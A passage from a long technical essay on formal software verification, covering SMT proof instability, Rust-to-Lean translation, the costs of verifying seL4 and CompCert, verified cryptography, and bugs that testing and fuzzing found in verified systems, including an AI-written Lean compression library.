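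A counterexample would need a position `j`, no later than `i`, whose element is larger than the new `ub`. If `j` is earlier than `i`, the old invariant guarantees that the element was no larger than the old `ub`, and `ub` never decreases. If `j` equals `i`, the `if` has just made `ub` at least as large as that element. The solver therefore reports that no counterexample exists, which proves the step. If one did exist, the solver could report its values. The solver may also stop without an answer or run out of time, and then the programmer doesn't know whether the code is wrong or the proof is too hard for the solver.

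The programmer wrote one invariant here and no proof steps. The specification is weak, though, because a function that always returned the largest 32-bit number would also satisfy it.

The solver's answer also depends on which arithmetic the tool gives it. Suppose we ask whether `(lo + hi) / 2` always lies between `lo` and `hi` when 0 ≤ `lo` ≤ `hi`. There is no counterexample with unbounded integers, but there are many with signed 8-bit integers, which can't exceed 127. If `lo` and `hi` are both 100, their sum wraps around from 200 to 200 − 256 = −56, so the computed midpoint is −28. Of the 8,256 pairs that meet the condition, 4,096 overflow, and all of these give a negative midpoint.

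Hoare distinguished three ways for a machine to handle overflow, and each gives a different result for the midpoint of 100 and 100. A machine that stops gives no midpoint. One that substitutes the largest number it can hold gives 127 / 2, which rounds down to 63. One that wraps around gives −28. The midpoint calculation is a pure function, so functional style wouldn't have prevented the overflow in Bentley's binary search, but unbounded integers would have.

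### Why no tool can find every invariant

Tools can find some invariants automatically, but a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 limits how far this can go. If a property depends only on what a program computes, not on how its text looks, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

No checker can decide, for every program, whether it sorts every list correctly. If one could, it could also decide whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. To find out whether a program A finishes, we could give the checker a new program that runs A, ignores the result, and then sorts its input. The new program sorts correctly exactly when A finishes.

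By Rice's theorem, no single procedure can give the right answer for every program. A proof about a particular program, such as the division loop, is still possible, and so are tools that sometimes fail to answer, such as Dafny and Verus.

The theorem also applies to functional programs, since its proof doesn't depend on changing memory. Allowing only functions that always finish, as provers do, doesn't help much either. For example, a function could take a number n and return 1 if program A finishes within n steps, and 0 otherwise. This function always finishes, but a procedure that could decide whether such functions return 0 for every n would again decide whether A ever finishes.

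No tool can find the invariant for every correct program, so a person or an AI sometimes has to supply one. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't produce a false proof, because the tool still checks that the loop preserves the invariant and that the postcondition follows. It is therefore reasonable to delegate invariants to AI. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) have AI agents write invariants and proofs for code in Microsoft's cryptographic library, and Lean checks the results.

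### How often solver proofs break

SMT solvers rely on rules of thumb to decide what to try next, so a proof can fail after an unrelated change, such as renaming a variable. Researchers call this proof instability. In *Mariposa*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) measured it on 17,043 queries from six finished projects. They varied each query without changing its meaning by shuffling its statements, renaming its symbols or giving the solver a new random seed. They made 60 variants of each kind and gave Z3, the solver behind most of these tools, a minute for each one. Roughly, they counted a query as unstable if Z3 solved between 5% and 95% of its variants, or if the three kinds of change gave conflicting results.

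With the newest version of Z3 at the time, 2.6% of the queries were unstable. The rate during development is probably higher, since these were final versions whose developers had presumably fixed the worst cases. Longer time limits helped only a little. Upgrading the solver often made things worse. 285 queries were stable under a 2019 version of Z3 but unstable under one from 2020, and two small changes to how Z3 sorted parts of a formula accounted for 192 of these.

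*Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) ran the same measuring tool on projects written in Verus and found less instability. The table gives results from both studies.

| Project | Verifier | Queries | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo | Dafny | 2,054 | 5.0% |
| Komodo, partly rewritten | Serval | 773 | 0.5% |
| VeriBetrKV | Dafny | 5,325 | 2.9% |
| VeriBetrKV, revised | Dafny with linear types | 5,600 | 3.1% |
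| DICE* | F* | 1,536 | 0.8% |
| vWasm | F* | 1,755 | 0.2% |
| IronKV | Verus | 363 | 0% |
| Splinter | Verus | 1,472 | 0.3% |

The projects differ in more than their tools, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference is due to Verus. Serval restricts programmers to a simpler logic in which a solver can in principle always reach an answer, but the Serval version of Komodo also has fewer features. The developers of vWasm told Zhou and colleagues that they had put a lot of manual work into keeping their queries stable.

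Later studies suggest that much of the problem is fixable. *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, by Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, attributes 78% of the instability in existing sets of queries to irrelevant material. The full query for one step of `upper_bound` contains plenty of it, running to about 6,000 lines mostly because Verus includes general axioms about vectors and other standard constructs. In *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues examined 11 unstable queries by hand and found a fixable cause for each. Six came from bugs in Z3, two from unsuitable settings, and three from hints about when to use a "for every" statement, which Z3 followed as documented but not as users expected. Eleven queries that the researchers happened to come across are weak evidence for a general claim, and each took several days of work. *Quantifying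 SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, by Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), also reports instability in another solver, cvc5, on queries from other kinds of tools.

Leonardo de Moura, who wrote Z3 with Nikolaj Bjørner before starting Lean, now argues for proof assistants. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* he complains that solver proofs often break when the solver changes or when somebody rewrites a specification in an equivalent way. He also objects that solvers return only pass or fail, which "gives AI nothing to learn from", whereas Lean shows the current goal and the available facts after every step. Bjørner and other researchers conjecture that this instability is mostly an engineering problem.

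De Moura is right about breakage. In a project with 5,000 queries, even a 2.6% rate means that 130 proofs might fail for no good reason. But Lean proofs need maintenance too. Ho and colleagues report that changes to the code or the tools typically require many repairs.

A prover's feedback can be more useful than the complaint suggests. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a proof in SPARK, a verifiable version of the language Ada, that the latest prover no longer accepted, although the code was still correct. An AI agent repaired the proof in about an hour by repeatedly running the prover, which identifies the conditions it can't establish. This is a single case, and Ochem works for AdaCore, which develops SPARK.

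Trust is another argument for proof assistants, since a bug in any of Z3's 519,367 lines of code could matter. That gap is narrowing too. Shah and colleagues wrote Sundance, a solver with 13,612 lines of its own code that produces a separately checkable proof for every query it solves. Within a minute, it solved 90.2% of the Verus queries they had set aside for testing. Z3 solved 97.7% when it also had to produce proofs.

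### Translating the side effects away

Some tools turn imperative code into pure functions before the proof begins. AutoCorres, which came out of the work on seL4, does this for C in the proof assistant Isabelle. It turns a C function into one that takes the state of memory as an argument and returns the new state. It also replaces machine numbers with ordinary whole numbers, adding conditions wherever the original could overflow. For the midpoint, `lo + hi` must fit in the machine's integer type. AutoCorres produces an Isabelle proof that each step of the translation is faithful, but users still have to trust the program that first reads the C.

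AutoCorres has to model memory, because C allows any number of pointers to the same cell. It keeps separate records for different types of data, so writing a number can't change a stored pointer. But two pointers to numbers may still refer to the same cell, and the user has to prove that they don't.

Rust makes a more thorough translation possible. Every value in Rust has one owner, and other code can borrow it. A borrow that allows changes is called mutable, and while it lasts, no other name gives access to the value. The compiler rejects programs that break this rule, so if `y` is a mutable borrow, `y := 2` can't change `x`. The programmer gets much of what separation logic provides without writing a proof.

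Aeneas uses this rule to translate Rust into Lean functions with no pointers or memory at all. Ho and colleagues give the example of a function that replaces a number with its remainder after division by 3,329, using multiplication and a shift instead of the slower division:

```
const Q: u64 = 3329;
const R: u64 = 1_290_168;     // 2^32 / Q, rounded up

fn reduce(x: &mut u64) {
    let quotient = (*x * R) >> 32;
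    *x = *x - quotient * Q;
}
```

Aeneas turns it into this:

```
def reduce (x : U64) : Result U64 := do
  let y ← x * R
  let quotient ← y >>> 32#i32
  let z ← quotient * Q
  x - z
```

The Rust function overwrites `x`, while the Lean function takes the old value and returns the new one. Each step in the Lean version either gives a number or fails, so an overflow appears as an explicit failure. For 5,000, the quotient is 1 and the result is 5,000 − 3,329 = 1,671. A two-line proof shows that for every `x` below 2 × 3,329 the function doesn't fail and returns the correct remainder. Aeneas turns loops into recursive functions, so proofs about them need induction.

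Unlike AutoCorres, Aeneas doesn't prove each translation correct, so its users have to trust it. Sources disagree about how much theory supports the method. *Corten* (2026) says that an argument connecting the translation to Rust's actual behaviour is still future work. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) cites a result by Aeneas's developers that their method is sound for programs in the simplified form of Rust that Aeneas takes as input. That result partly fills the gap *Corten* describes, but it doesn't cover the step from Rust to the simplified form or bugs in Aeneas itself, both of which Ho and colleagues list among the things they trust.

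Verus uses the same ownership rules but sends the resulting query to a solver. In the simplified query for `upper_bound`, the vector is an object with a length and elements, and memory addresses don't appear. For raw pointers, which ordinary Rust doesn't track, Verus requires a permission to use the memory cell the pointer refers to. The permission exists only in the proof, and the ownership rules prevent code from copying it, so it serves the same purpose as `x ↦ 1` in separation logic.

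VeriBetrKV, a database component, gives some idea of how much ownership helps. The original version used Dafny's standard method for reasoning about memory, and a later version used linear types, which restrict copying much as Rust does. The solver handled the later version's queries faster, but they were no more stable.

Helm's claim is strongest for code that these rules don't cover. Aeneas doesn't support raw pointers, concurrency, or data that a program can change through shared references, so people have to model functions that use them by hand. For other code, removing side effects still leaves most of the work. Ho and colleagues needed 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of Rust, or about 14 to 1, even though Aeneas had already removed the need to reason about memory. That total includes formal versions of the cryptographic standards, so the proofs alone took fewer lines. But insertion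 sort, which had no side effects to begin with, needed about 8 lines of proof for each line of program.

Helm was right that pure functions are easier to reason about, which is why AutoCorres and Aeneas produce them. This doesn't mean programmers have to write in a functional language. In the 2013 discussion, jimrandomh predicted that tools could translate much imperative code into functional form, and Aeneas now does this for a large part of Rust.

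## Large programs that have been verified, and what it cost

The developers of seL4 wrote their microkernel first in Haskell, as a prototype they never planned to ship, and then in C. Operating system developers usually start from the hardware and work up, for speed, while people who write proofs start from a simple mathematical model and work down. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the Haskell prototype as a compromise that both groups could use. The system programmers ran it on a simulated processor with ordinary programs on top, and the proof engineers used a tool to translate it into Isabelle.

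The team used a restricted part of Haskell and proved that every function finishes, which avoids the problems that never-ending programs cause for equational reasoning. They then rewrote the kernel in C by hand, because any Haskell program needs a runtime system to manage its memory. Haskell's runtime is much bigger than seL4, so it would have been hard to verify, and the way it reclaims memory doesn't suit a kernel that must meet deadlines.

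### Three descriptions of one kernel

The correctness proof connects three descriptions of seL4. The abstract specification defines the effect of every request a program can make of the kernel, but not how the kernel achieves it. The executable specification, translated from Haskell, adds the algorithms and data structures. The C code adds the details of memory layout.

The scheduler chooses which thread (a part of a program that can run separately) runs next. In the original abstract specification, it may choose any ready thread or the idle thread, which does nothing. In the executable specification, it searches queues from highest to lowest priority and takes the first ready thread. The C code does the same search using arrays and pointers.

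Suppose threads A and B are ready to run in seL4, A has the higher priority, and C is waiting for a message. The abstract specification lets the scheduler run A, B or the idle thread, while the executable specification requires it to run A. The executable scheduler refines the abstract one, meaning that every choice it can make is also open to the abstract one. If it could ever run C, the proof would fail. But a kernel that always ran the idle thread would also refine this abstract scheduler, so readers who want to confirm that seL4 respects priorities have to read the executable specification, which the C code also refines.

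To prove refinement, the team first defined when a state of the detailed version matches a state of the abstract one. For example, seL4 controls access through capabilities, which are tokens that give a program authority over something such as a block of memory. It also records which capability came from which. The abstract specification keeps this record as a tree, and the executable specification keeps it as a linked list. The two states match if the list and the tree record the same ancestry. The team then showed that whenever the detailed version takes a step from a matching state, the abstract version can take a step to a matching state. By induction, the abstract version can match runs of any length.

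One such proof connects the executable specification to the abstract one, and another connects the C code to the executable specification. Together they show that the C code does nothing the abstract specification forbids. So any Hoare triple that holds for the abstract specification also holds for the C code.

Most of the work went into invariants, which are properties that must stay true whatever the kernel does. The team proved more than 150 of them. One is that if a capability to reply to a thread exists, that thread is waiting for a reply. This connects one object to the state of another elsewhere in memory, so code that handles either object could break the invariant.

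The verification also found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that student projects and work on a version for Intel processors had found before it began in earnest. Comparing these numbers somewhat overstates the advantage of proof over testing, since student projects aren't a systematic test campaign. Many of the mistakes found in the project were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, and many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The earlier proof, between the two specifications, led to about 500 changes, roughly half of them to fix bugs in the design.

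### What seL4 cost

Klein and colleagues give the effort in person-years, where a person-year is one person's work for a year. Their figures for the kernel, the original proof and the binary are estimates, while those for the other extensions come from weekly records.

| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Design, Haskell prototype, C code, documentation and testing | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
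| Writing the two specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 8 |
| Proof from executable specification to C | 3 |
| Later: proof of a faster path for messages | 0.4 |
| Later: proofs of security properties | 4.1 |
| Later: proof about the compiled binary | 2 |
| Later: specification and proof of how a system's capabilities are laid out | 2 |

The seL4 kernel and its original proof took 22.7 person-years, and later work brings the total to about 31. Writers have often misreported these numbers. A 2012 article claimed that a system built this way costs about 25 times as much as one built without verification or testing. Gernot Heiser, one of the kernel's developers, wrote in 2015 that he had no idea where the 25 came from. His colleague Toby (2015) suggested that it may have come from comparing the roughly 25 person-years people used to quote for seL4 with the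 one person-year a crude but usable kernel might take. He recommended the 2014 paper as the authoritative source.

By that paper's figures, the kernel with its proof took about ten times as much work as the kernel alone. The developers forecast that a second team with the same tools would need only 8 person-years to build a new kernel and prove it correct, which they call twice the effort of ordinary development. They based that comparison on 4 person-years of ordinary development, an estimate from a standard formula that uses the number of lines of code. The team actually built seL4 in 2.2 person-years, and measured against that, the ratio would be closer to 3.6.

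They also put the cost at $362 per line of code, compared with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 for software certified to a high level without such a proof. Their 2009 paper had printed that rule of thumb as $10,000, which they later called "an embarrassing typo". The claim that verified software is cheaper than other high-assurance software depends on this rule of thumb.

The split in effort between the two proofs bears on Helm's argument for functional programming. The step down to C, with its pointers and machine arithmetic, took 3 person-years. The step between the two specifications, which contains no C, took 8, and about 80% of that went into invariants. Translating the kernel into functional form made its use of shared state explicit but did not remove that state, so the developers still had to prove that every operation preserved its invariants. However, they think Haskell discouraged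 unnecessary side effects. New programmers who experimented in C kept breaking invariants by accident, though the team describes this evidence as anecdotal.

### Proving that secrets stay secret

The team also proved properties of the abstract specification, beginning with integrity, which means that a program can't change anything it has no authority to change. Integrity carries over to the C code by refinement. The integrity proof took 7.4 person-months, and the developers estimate that proving integrity directly for the C code would have taken at least ten times as long.

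Refinement doesn't preserve confidentiality in the same way. Suppose the specification lets the scheduler choose either A or B. An implementation that chose A when a secret bit was 1 and B when it was 0 would satisfy the specification, but anyone who watched the schedule could read the secret. To rule this out, the team removed such free choices from the abstract specification and repaired the existing proofs to match, which took 18.5 person-months. Changing the scheduler and proving confidentiality took another 22. The proof revealed many ways for information to leak, some of which surprised people who had worked on the kernel for years. The team closed most of these leaks by restricting how users configure the system, and only the scheduler needed a substantive change to the C code.

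### CompCert's theorem

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and his colleagues wrote and proved correct in Rocq, then called Coq. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, defines a program's behaviour as the sequence of inputs and outputs it performs, together with whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong", for example by reading past the end of an array. For a source program S and compiled code C, the theorem has this form:

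```
If    compile(S) = OK(C),
and   S has behaviour B,
and   B does not go wrong,
then  C has behaviour B.
```

So if somebody has proved that S meets a specification of its behaviour, C meets it too. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, as Leroy points out, so only testing can show that CompCert compiles the programs people care about. The theorem also doesn't cover source programs that go wrong. *The structure of CompCert*, by AbsInt, the company that sells the compiler, gives the example of a program that writes to the third element of a two-element array. The compiled program might finish normally or jump to an unpredictable place, depending on what is stored where the third element would be.

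This second exclusion mattered to the seL4 team, who tried CompCert so that they would no longer have to trust GCC, their usual compiler. At first, the kernel crashed when compiled with CompCert because the team's linker scripts, which control how the pieces of a compiled program are assembled, relied on GCC behavior that the C standard doesn't guarantee. The team fixed this easily. A deeper problem was that kernel code deliberately breaks the C standard in places, for instance by turning numbers into memory addresses, and CompCert's theorem, as the team understood it, doesn't apply to such code.

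They checked GCC's output instead. One tool translated the machine code into logical formulas, using a detailed model of the ARM processor, and SMT solvers then checked that each function did only what the C version allowed. This worked at a modest level of GCC optimization for every function in the original proof except those that control the hardware directly. At the higher level developers normally use, it worked for 214 of 266 functions in 2014. The modest level typically made the kernel's operations 15% to 25% slower.

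### A compiler written as a function

Functional programming played a larger part in CompCert than in seL4. Leroy wrote the compiler in the pure functional language inside Coq, so he could reason about it by induction and by substituting equal expressions, without Hoare's rules. Most algorithms in compiler textbooks change data in place, so he had to rewrite them in functional form. Extraction then translated the result into OCaml.

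A compiler has to fit a program's many temporary values into a processor's few registers, and two values needed at the same time can't share one. This is equivalent to colouring the points of a graph so that no two connected points have the same colour. The best methods use rules of thumb that are difficult to prove correct, so the CompCert compiler uses an unverified program to find a colouring and a small verified program to check that connected points have different colours. If the check fails, the compiler stops with an error. A bug in the unverified program can therefore prevent compilation but can't produce wrong code.

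The first version was 42,000 lines of Coq and took about 3 person-years. About 14% of the lines were the compiler, 10% defined the meaning of the languages involved, and 76% were proof. On a small set of test programs, the compiled code ran 7% slower than GCC's at the first level of optimization and 12% slower than at the second. Users had to trust Coq, the extraction tool, the OCaml compiler, the definitions of C and of the processor's instructions, and the unverified parser, assembler and linker.

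*Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) reports that CompCert had grown to 50,000 lines and taken four person-years by 2011. AbsInt puts a later version, which has a verified parser, at 100,000 lines and six person-years. A separate tool can now check the output of the assembler and linker for one family of processors. AbsInt says that the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen qualified CompCert for a nuclear-energy project in 2017, and that Airbus uses it for undisclosed projects.

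### A compiler that compiles itself

CompCert users still have to trust the extraction tool and the OCaml compiler, neither of which has been proved correct. The developers of CakeML, a dialect of ML with its own verified compiler, removed the need to trust such tools by running their compiler on itself inside the proof assistant HOL4.

1. The developers write the compiler as a function in HOL4's logic and prove that the machine code it returns behaves like the source program it was given.
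2. A tool translates this function into a CakeML program and proves that the program computes the same function.
3. HOL4 evaluates the compiler function on that program, with every step justified by the logic, and gets machine code.
4. The theorem from the first step, applied to this one program, shows that the machine code implements the compiler.

According to CakeML's project page, the result is a binary that provably implements the compiler. Users still have to trust HOL4 and its model of the processor, but no unverified compiler has processed the code.

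The CakeML project recommends building other applications the same way, by writing them as functions in HOL4 and letting the tools generate the code and its proof. For programs that change arrays or perform input and output, developers can use a version of separation logic. In *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems*, Myreen (2021) reports applications proved correct down to their machine code and, in some cases, down to the hardware that runs it. In those cases, the proof also covers the link from compiled code to hardware, which the seL4 proof assumes.

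### Cryptography, where the specification already exists

Far more people use verified cryptography than verified compilers. Firefox includes code from HACL*, a library that researchers wrote and verified in F* and then compiled to C. Cryptographic programs are well suited to proof because they are short and a public standard defines what each one must compute.

Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company turns such standards into Lean. The Lean specification has loops and array updates where the standard does, so a reviewer can compare the two more easily. The proofs then connect this specification to Rust code through Aeneas. Microsoft is adding verified code for several algorithms, including AES-GCM, a common encryption method, to the Windows and Linux versions of SymCrypt. Ho and colleagues had AI agents write proofs for this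 project, so its person-years wouldn't be comparable with seL4's.

### Cedar's model and its Rust code

Cedar is Amazon's language for access rules, such as which employees may open which files. Applications use Cedar's engine to check whether each request is allowed, and a wrong answer could expose private data. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, first writes each core component as an executable model in Lean and proves properties of the model. It then writes the production version in Rust, with attention to speed. AWS chose to test rather than prove that the two versions match, by running both on random policies and requests and comparing the results.

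Like the Haskell prototype for seL4, the model is a readable functional program that specifies exactly what the fast version should do. According to Lean's developers, it is about a tenth of the size of the production code and takes 5 microseconds per test. *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026), a talk by an AWS engineer, reports about 100 million comparisons a night. At 5 microseconds each, running the Lean model for a night's tests takes less than ten minutes of computing time.

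Amazon has a proof about the model and strong evidence, but no proof, that the Rust code agrees with it. Random tests are good at finding differences that affect many inputs, but they would probably miss one as rare as the overflow in Bentley's binary search. However, the tests continue to run automatically when somebody rewrites the Rust code for speed, and nobody has to repair a proof about pointers. For seL4, proving that the C code matched the functional version took 3 person-years, even after the team had built the tools. A company that changes its product often may reasonably prefer the tests. Pant mentions Verus and Aeneas as ways to prove more about the Rust code.

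### Lines of proof per line of code

The table compares the amount of proof with the amount of code for the projects that report both. The seL4 figures come from the 2014 paper and from Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed the kernel. The SymCrypt figures come from Ho and colleagues.

| Program | Verified code | Proof | Lines of proof per line of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, original proof | 7,500 lines of C | 200,000 lines of Isabelle | 27 |
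| seL4, faster path for messages | 287 lines of C | 5,913 lines of Isabelle | 21 |
| CompCert, first version | about 5,900 lines of Coq | about 31,900 lines of Coq | 5 |
| SymCrypt | 16,700 lines of Rust | 237,000 lines of Lean, including specifications | 14 |

By 2014, seL4's proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, nearly 50 times the length of the roughly 10,000-line kernel, because the team had proved more about the same code. A high ratio of proof to code can therefore mean that a program was hard to verify or that its developers proved a lot about it.

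CompCert's low ratio and faster development may be due to its functional style or to the kind of program it is. Leroy's team produced nearly 2,000 lines of verified compiler per person-year, while the seL4 team produced about 550 lines of verified C per person-year, even excluding the nine person-years spent on tools. But a compiler is close to a pure function, since it takes one program and returns another, while a kernel manages memory and devices that many programs share. Nobody has verified the same large program in both styles, so these figures can't separate the effects of style and task.

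### What happens when the code changes

A proof applies to one version of a program, so the seL4 team automatically reruns all its Isabelle proofs after every change, as other teams rerun their tests. The failures show which parts need repair.

| Change to seL4 | Work to make the change | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimization | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New system call that combines a few existing ones | 1 day | less than a quarter of a person-month |
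| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Single-use capabilities for replying to messages | less than 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |

The last of these changes involved few lines of code but took 17% as much effort as the original proof. Previously, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions. The new capabilities were created whenever a message arrived and deleted after one use, so the team had to prove that those conditions held in many new places. Where they didn't, the team had to weaken existing invariants or add special cases, then prove the altered invariants again for the whole kernel.

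Changes to the C code alone took much less effort, since they usually left the larger proof about the design intact. Knowing the invariants sometimes helped, and in one case made it clear that an optimization of about 20 lines needed only one line.

Developers skip some improvements to verified code because each change would require more proof work. In 2014, the verified code for passing a message took 227 processor cycles, while the team's best unverified version took 188. The developers saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but the best code depends on the processor model, and they didn't think each small gain was worth another round of proof. However, they report that after verification they no longer had to fix implementation bugs in the code that the proof covers.

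seL4 has continued to change since then. Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* lists proofs for further processors, including 64-bit Intel chips, and for many new features. The costs above are from the kernel's first decade, before AI agents could take over any of the repairs.

### The projects that didn't finish

These projects show that large programs can be verified, but they are a poor guide to how much work it would take to verify an arbitrary program. The seL4 team designed their kernel to make the proof easier. They moved device drivers out of it, ran it on one processor core, allowed interrupts only at chosen points, and banned several features of C. Leroy calls CompCert's compilation methods textbook technology from the early 1990s. Cryptographic standards rarely change once adopted, and Cedar's core consists of a few components that a short functional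 program can describe.

Klein and colleagues list earlier attempts to verify operating systems, including some that failed. In the 1970s, a project at the University of California, Los Angeles, finished 90% of its specification but only 20% of its implementation proofs after five person-years, and the simplifications it needed made the kernel about ten times slower. The Provably Secure Operating System project never completed a substantial proof about its code. VFiasco, an attempt at a kernel written in C++, produced a careful model of the language but didn't verify much of the kernel. A German project set out to verify Hyper-V, Microsoft's program for running several operating systems on one machine, then gave up and demonstrated its methods on a small, idealized substitute.

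All four projects produced publications, but a company that abandons a proof has little reason to announce it, so we can't calculate how often such projects succeed. If effort grew in proportion to size, verifying a million lines of C would take about 2,600 person-years at seL4's original rate, and about 900 at the rate its developers forecast for a second kernel. The experience with reply capabilities suggests that effort could grow faster than that, since every new feature has to preserve the invariants of all the old ones.

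## What bug hunts found in verified software

The seL4 developers report that they no longer have to fix implementation bugs in the code their proof covers, but they are assessing their own work. Outsiders have searched verified programs for bugs using random tests, hostile inputs and close reading. They found bugs in most of these programs, usually in parts the proofs didn't cover.

### Random programs against eleven compilers

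*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each of which ends by printing a checksum of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If one compiler's version printed a different checksum from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong, so the researchers could find bugs without knowing the right answer in advance.

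This works only if each program has a single correct meaning. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed integer, where a compiler may do anything, and another 52 where it may choose between several options. Csmith analyses each program while generating it and discards any fragment that might lead to either kind of behaviour.

Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, compiled a short function so that it treated 1 as greater than 255.

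CompCert, the verified compiler, was one of the 11. The first wrong-code bug that Yang and colleagues found in it involved the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true, but the code CompCert generated returned false. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which prepares C code for the verified part of the compiler. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to part of the front end.

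Two more bugs came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. The instruction that reserves stack memory stores the amount as a signed 16-bit number, which can't go below −32,768, but the description set no limit. CompCert therefore produced an instruction with −44,432. The proof was valid for the processor as described. Only the unverified assembler prevented a wrong program, by rejecting the instruction.

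Csmith found many bugs in the middle stages of the other compilers, where most optimization happens, but none in CompCert's. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, CompCert's development version was the only compiler that Csmith could not get to produce wrong code. I find this the best evidence in the section that proof works, because the same test had found bugs in every other compiler, and in the commercial ones within hours. The evidence is limited, though, because Csmith didn't then generate floating-point arithmetic, strings, recursion or dynamic memory allocation.

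Testing also improved the unverified compilers. In an experiment with a million random programs generated by Csmith, LLVM 2.8 produced wrong code at a rate of 0.0002%, down from 0.03% for the previous version. But LLVM's developers had been fixing bugs found with Csmith, so testing with Csmith's programs makes LLVM 2.8 look more reliable than it was.

### Where verified code meets the network

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, and the copies must stay consistent even when messages get lost and machines crash. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three verified research prototypes: IronFleet, written in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, written in Coq. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications and by testing the servers with a tool that duplicated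 and reordered messages and made requests to the operating system fail.

| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Verified protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shim layer is the code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Most of the bugs there came from false assumptions about one or the other. Verdi's shim treated the result of a single network read as a client's whole request, and crashed when the read returned only part of it. It also discarded the old snapshot of its data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Chapar's algorithm needs a reliable network, but its shim used UDP, a protocol that can lose or repeat messages. A repeated message could overwrite new data with old.

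One of the eleven shim-layer bugs was a crash in code that Coq had generated from a verified function. The function recursively builds a list of the entries that a lagging server has missed, and each entry adds a nested call that uses stack memory. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack space. The proof covers the list that the function returns but not the stack memory it uses, because Coq's logic has no stack. Functional programs are particularly prone to this problem because they often use recursion where imperative programs use loops.

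Both specification bugs would have let a faulty program pass. IronFleet's servers ignore repeated requests, which matters if a request is to move money, for example. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and didn't regard it as part of the guarantee. In Chapar, a check in a sample program tested a condition that an `if` statement had just established, so the check could never fail.

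The worst bug in the tools resulted from two mistakes. IronFleet came with a copy of the prover Z3 that crashed because its supporting libraries were built for a different type of processor. The program that ran the verifier stopped reading the output at Dafny's summary line, which reported no errors, and missed the next line, which reported the crash. As a result, it accepted every program, including one with a false assertion.

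The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and specifically looked for mistakes in how the verified systems implemented their protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement. Protocols are notoriously hard to get right, but the researchers found no protocol bugs. A year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems contained 12. The researchers note that these totals aren't comparable, because the unverified systems are larger and have far more users to find bugs. Still, verification seems to have removed the bugs from the most difficult part of the systems, but not from the code for reading files and sockets.

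Fonseca and colleagues therefore recommend testing the boundary of a proof. Their tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs. One tool randomly disables pieces of a program and reruns the verifier. If the proof still passes, the specification never required that piece, and a developer should find out why.

### A compression library written by Claude

In early 2026 Claude agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, in Lean, and proved a theorem about it with little human guidance. With shorter names, the theorem is:

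```
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (small : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

The proof shows that if you compress less than a gigabyte of data at any level and then decompress the result, you get the original data back without an error. According to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, the size limit is left over from how the AI built the proof, and a human engineer would probably have removed it.

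Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy the theorem, so zlib's existing tests were needed to show that lean-zip handles the zlib format. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, and an attacker would send other data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an April 2026 post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attack on lean-zip, a program partly verified in Lean. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that the attacker, a Claude agent, wouldn't know the code was verified. The agent spent about 19 hours running 16 fuzzers, programs that feed altered inputs to their target and watch for crashes. It also wrote 48 input files itself, modelled on known attacks on zlib. After about 105.8 million executions, it had found no memory faults in lean-zip's verified code, but it had found one bug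 in lean-zip's unverified archive parser and another in Lean's runtime.

A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger both bugs. A ZIP archive records the compressed size of each file in it, and the parser calls the runtime to read that many bytes without checking the number against the archive's actual length. If the recorded size is several exabytes, the program runs out of memory and crashes, so this is a denial-of-service bug.

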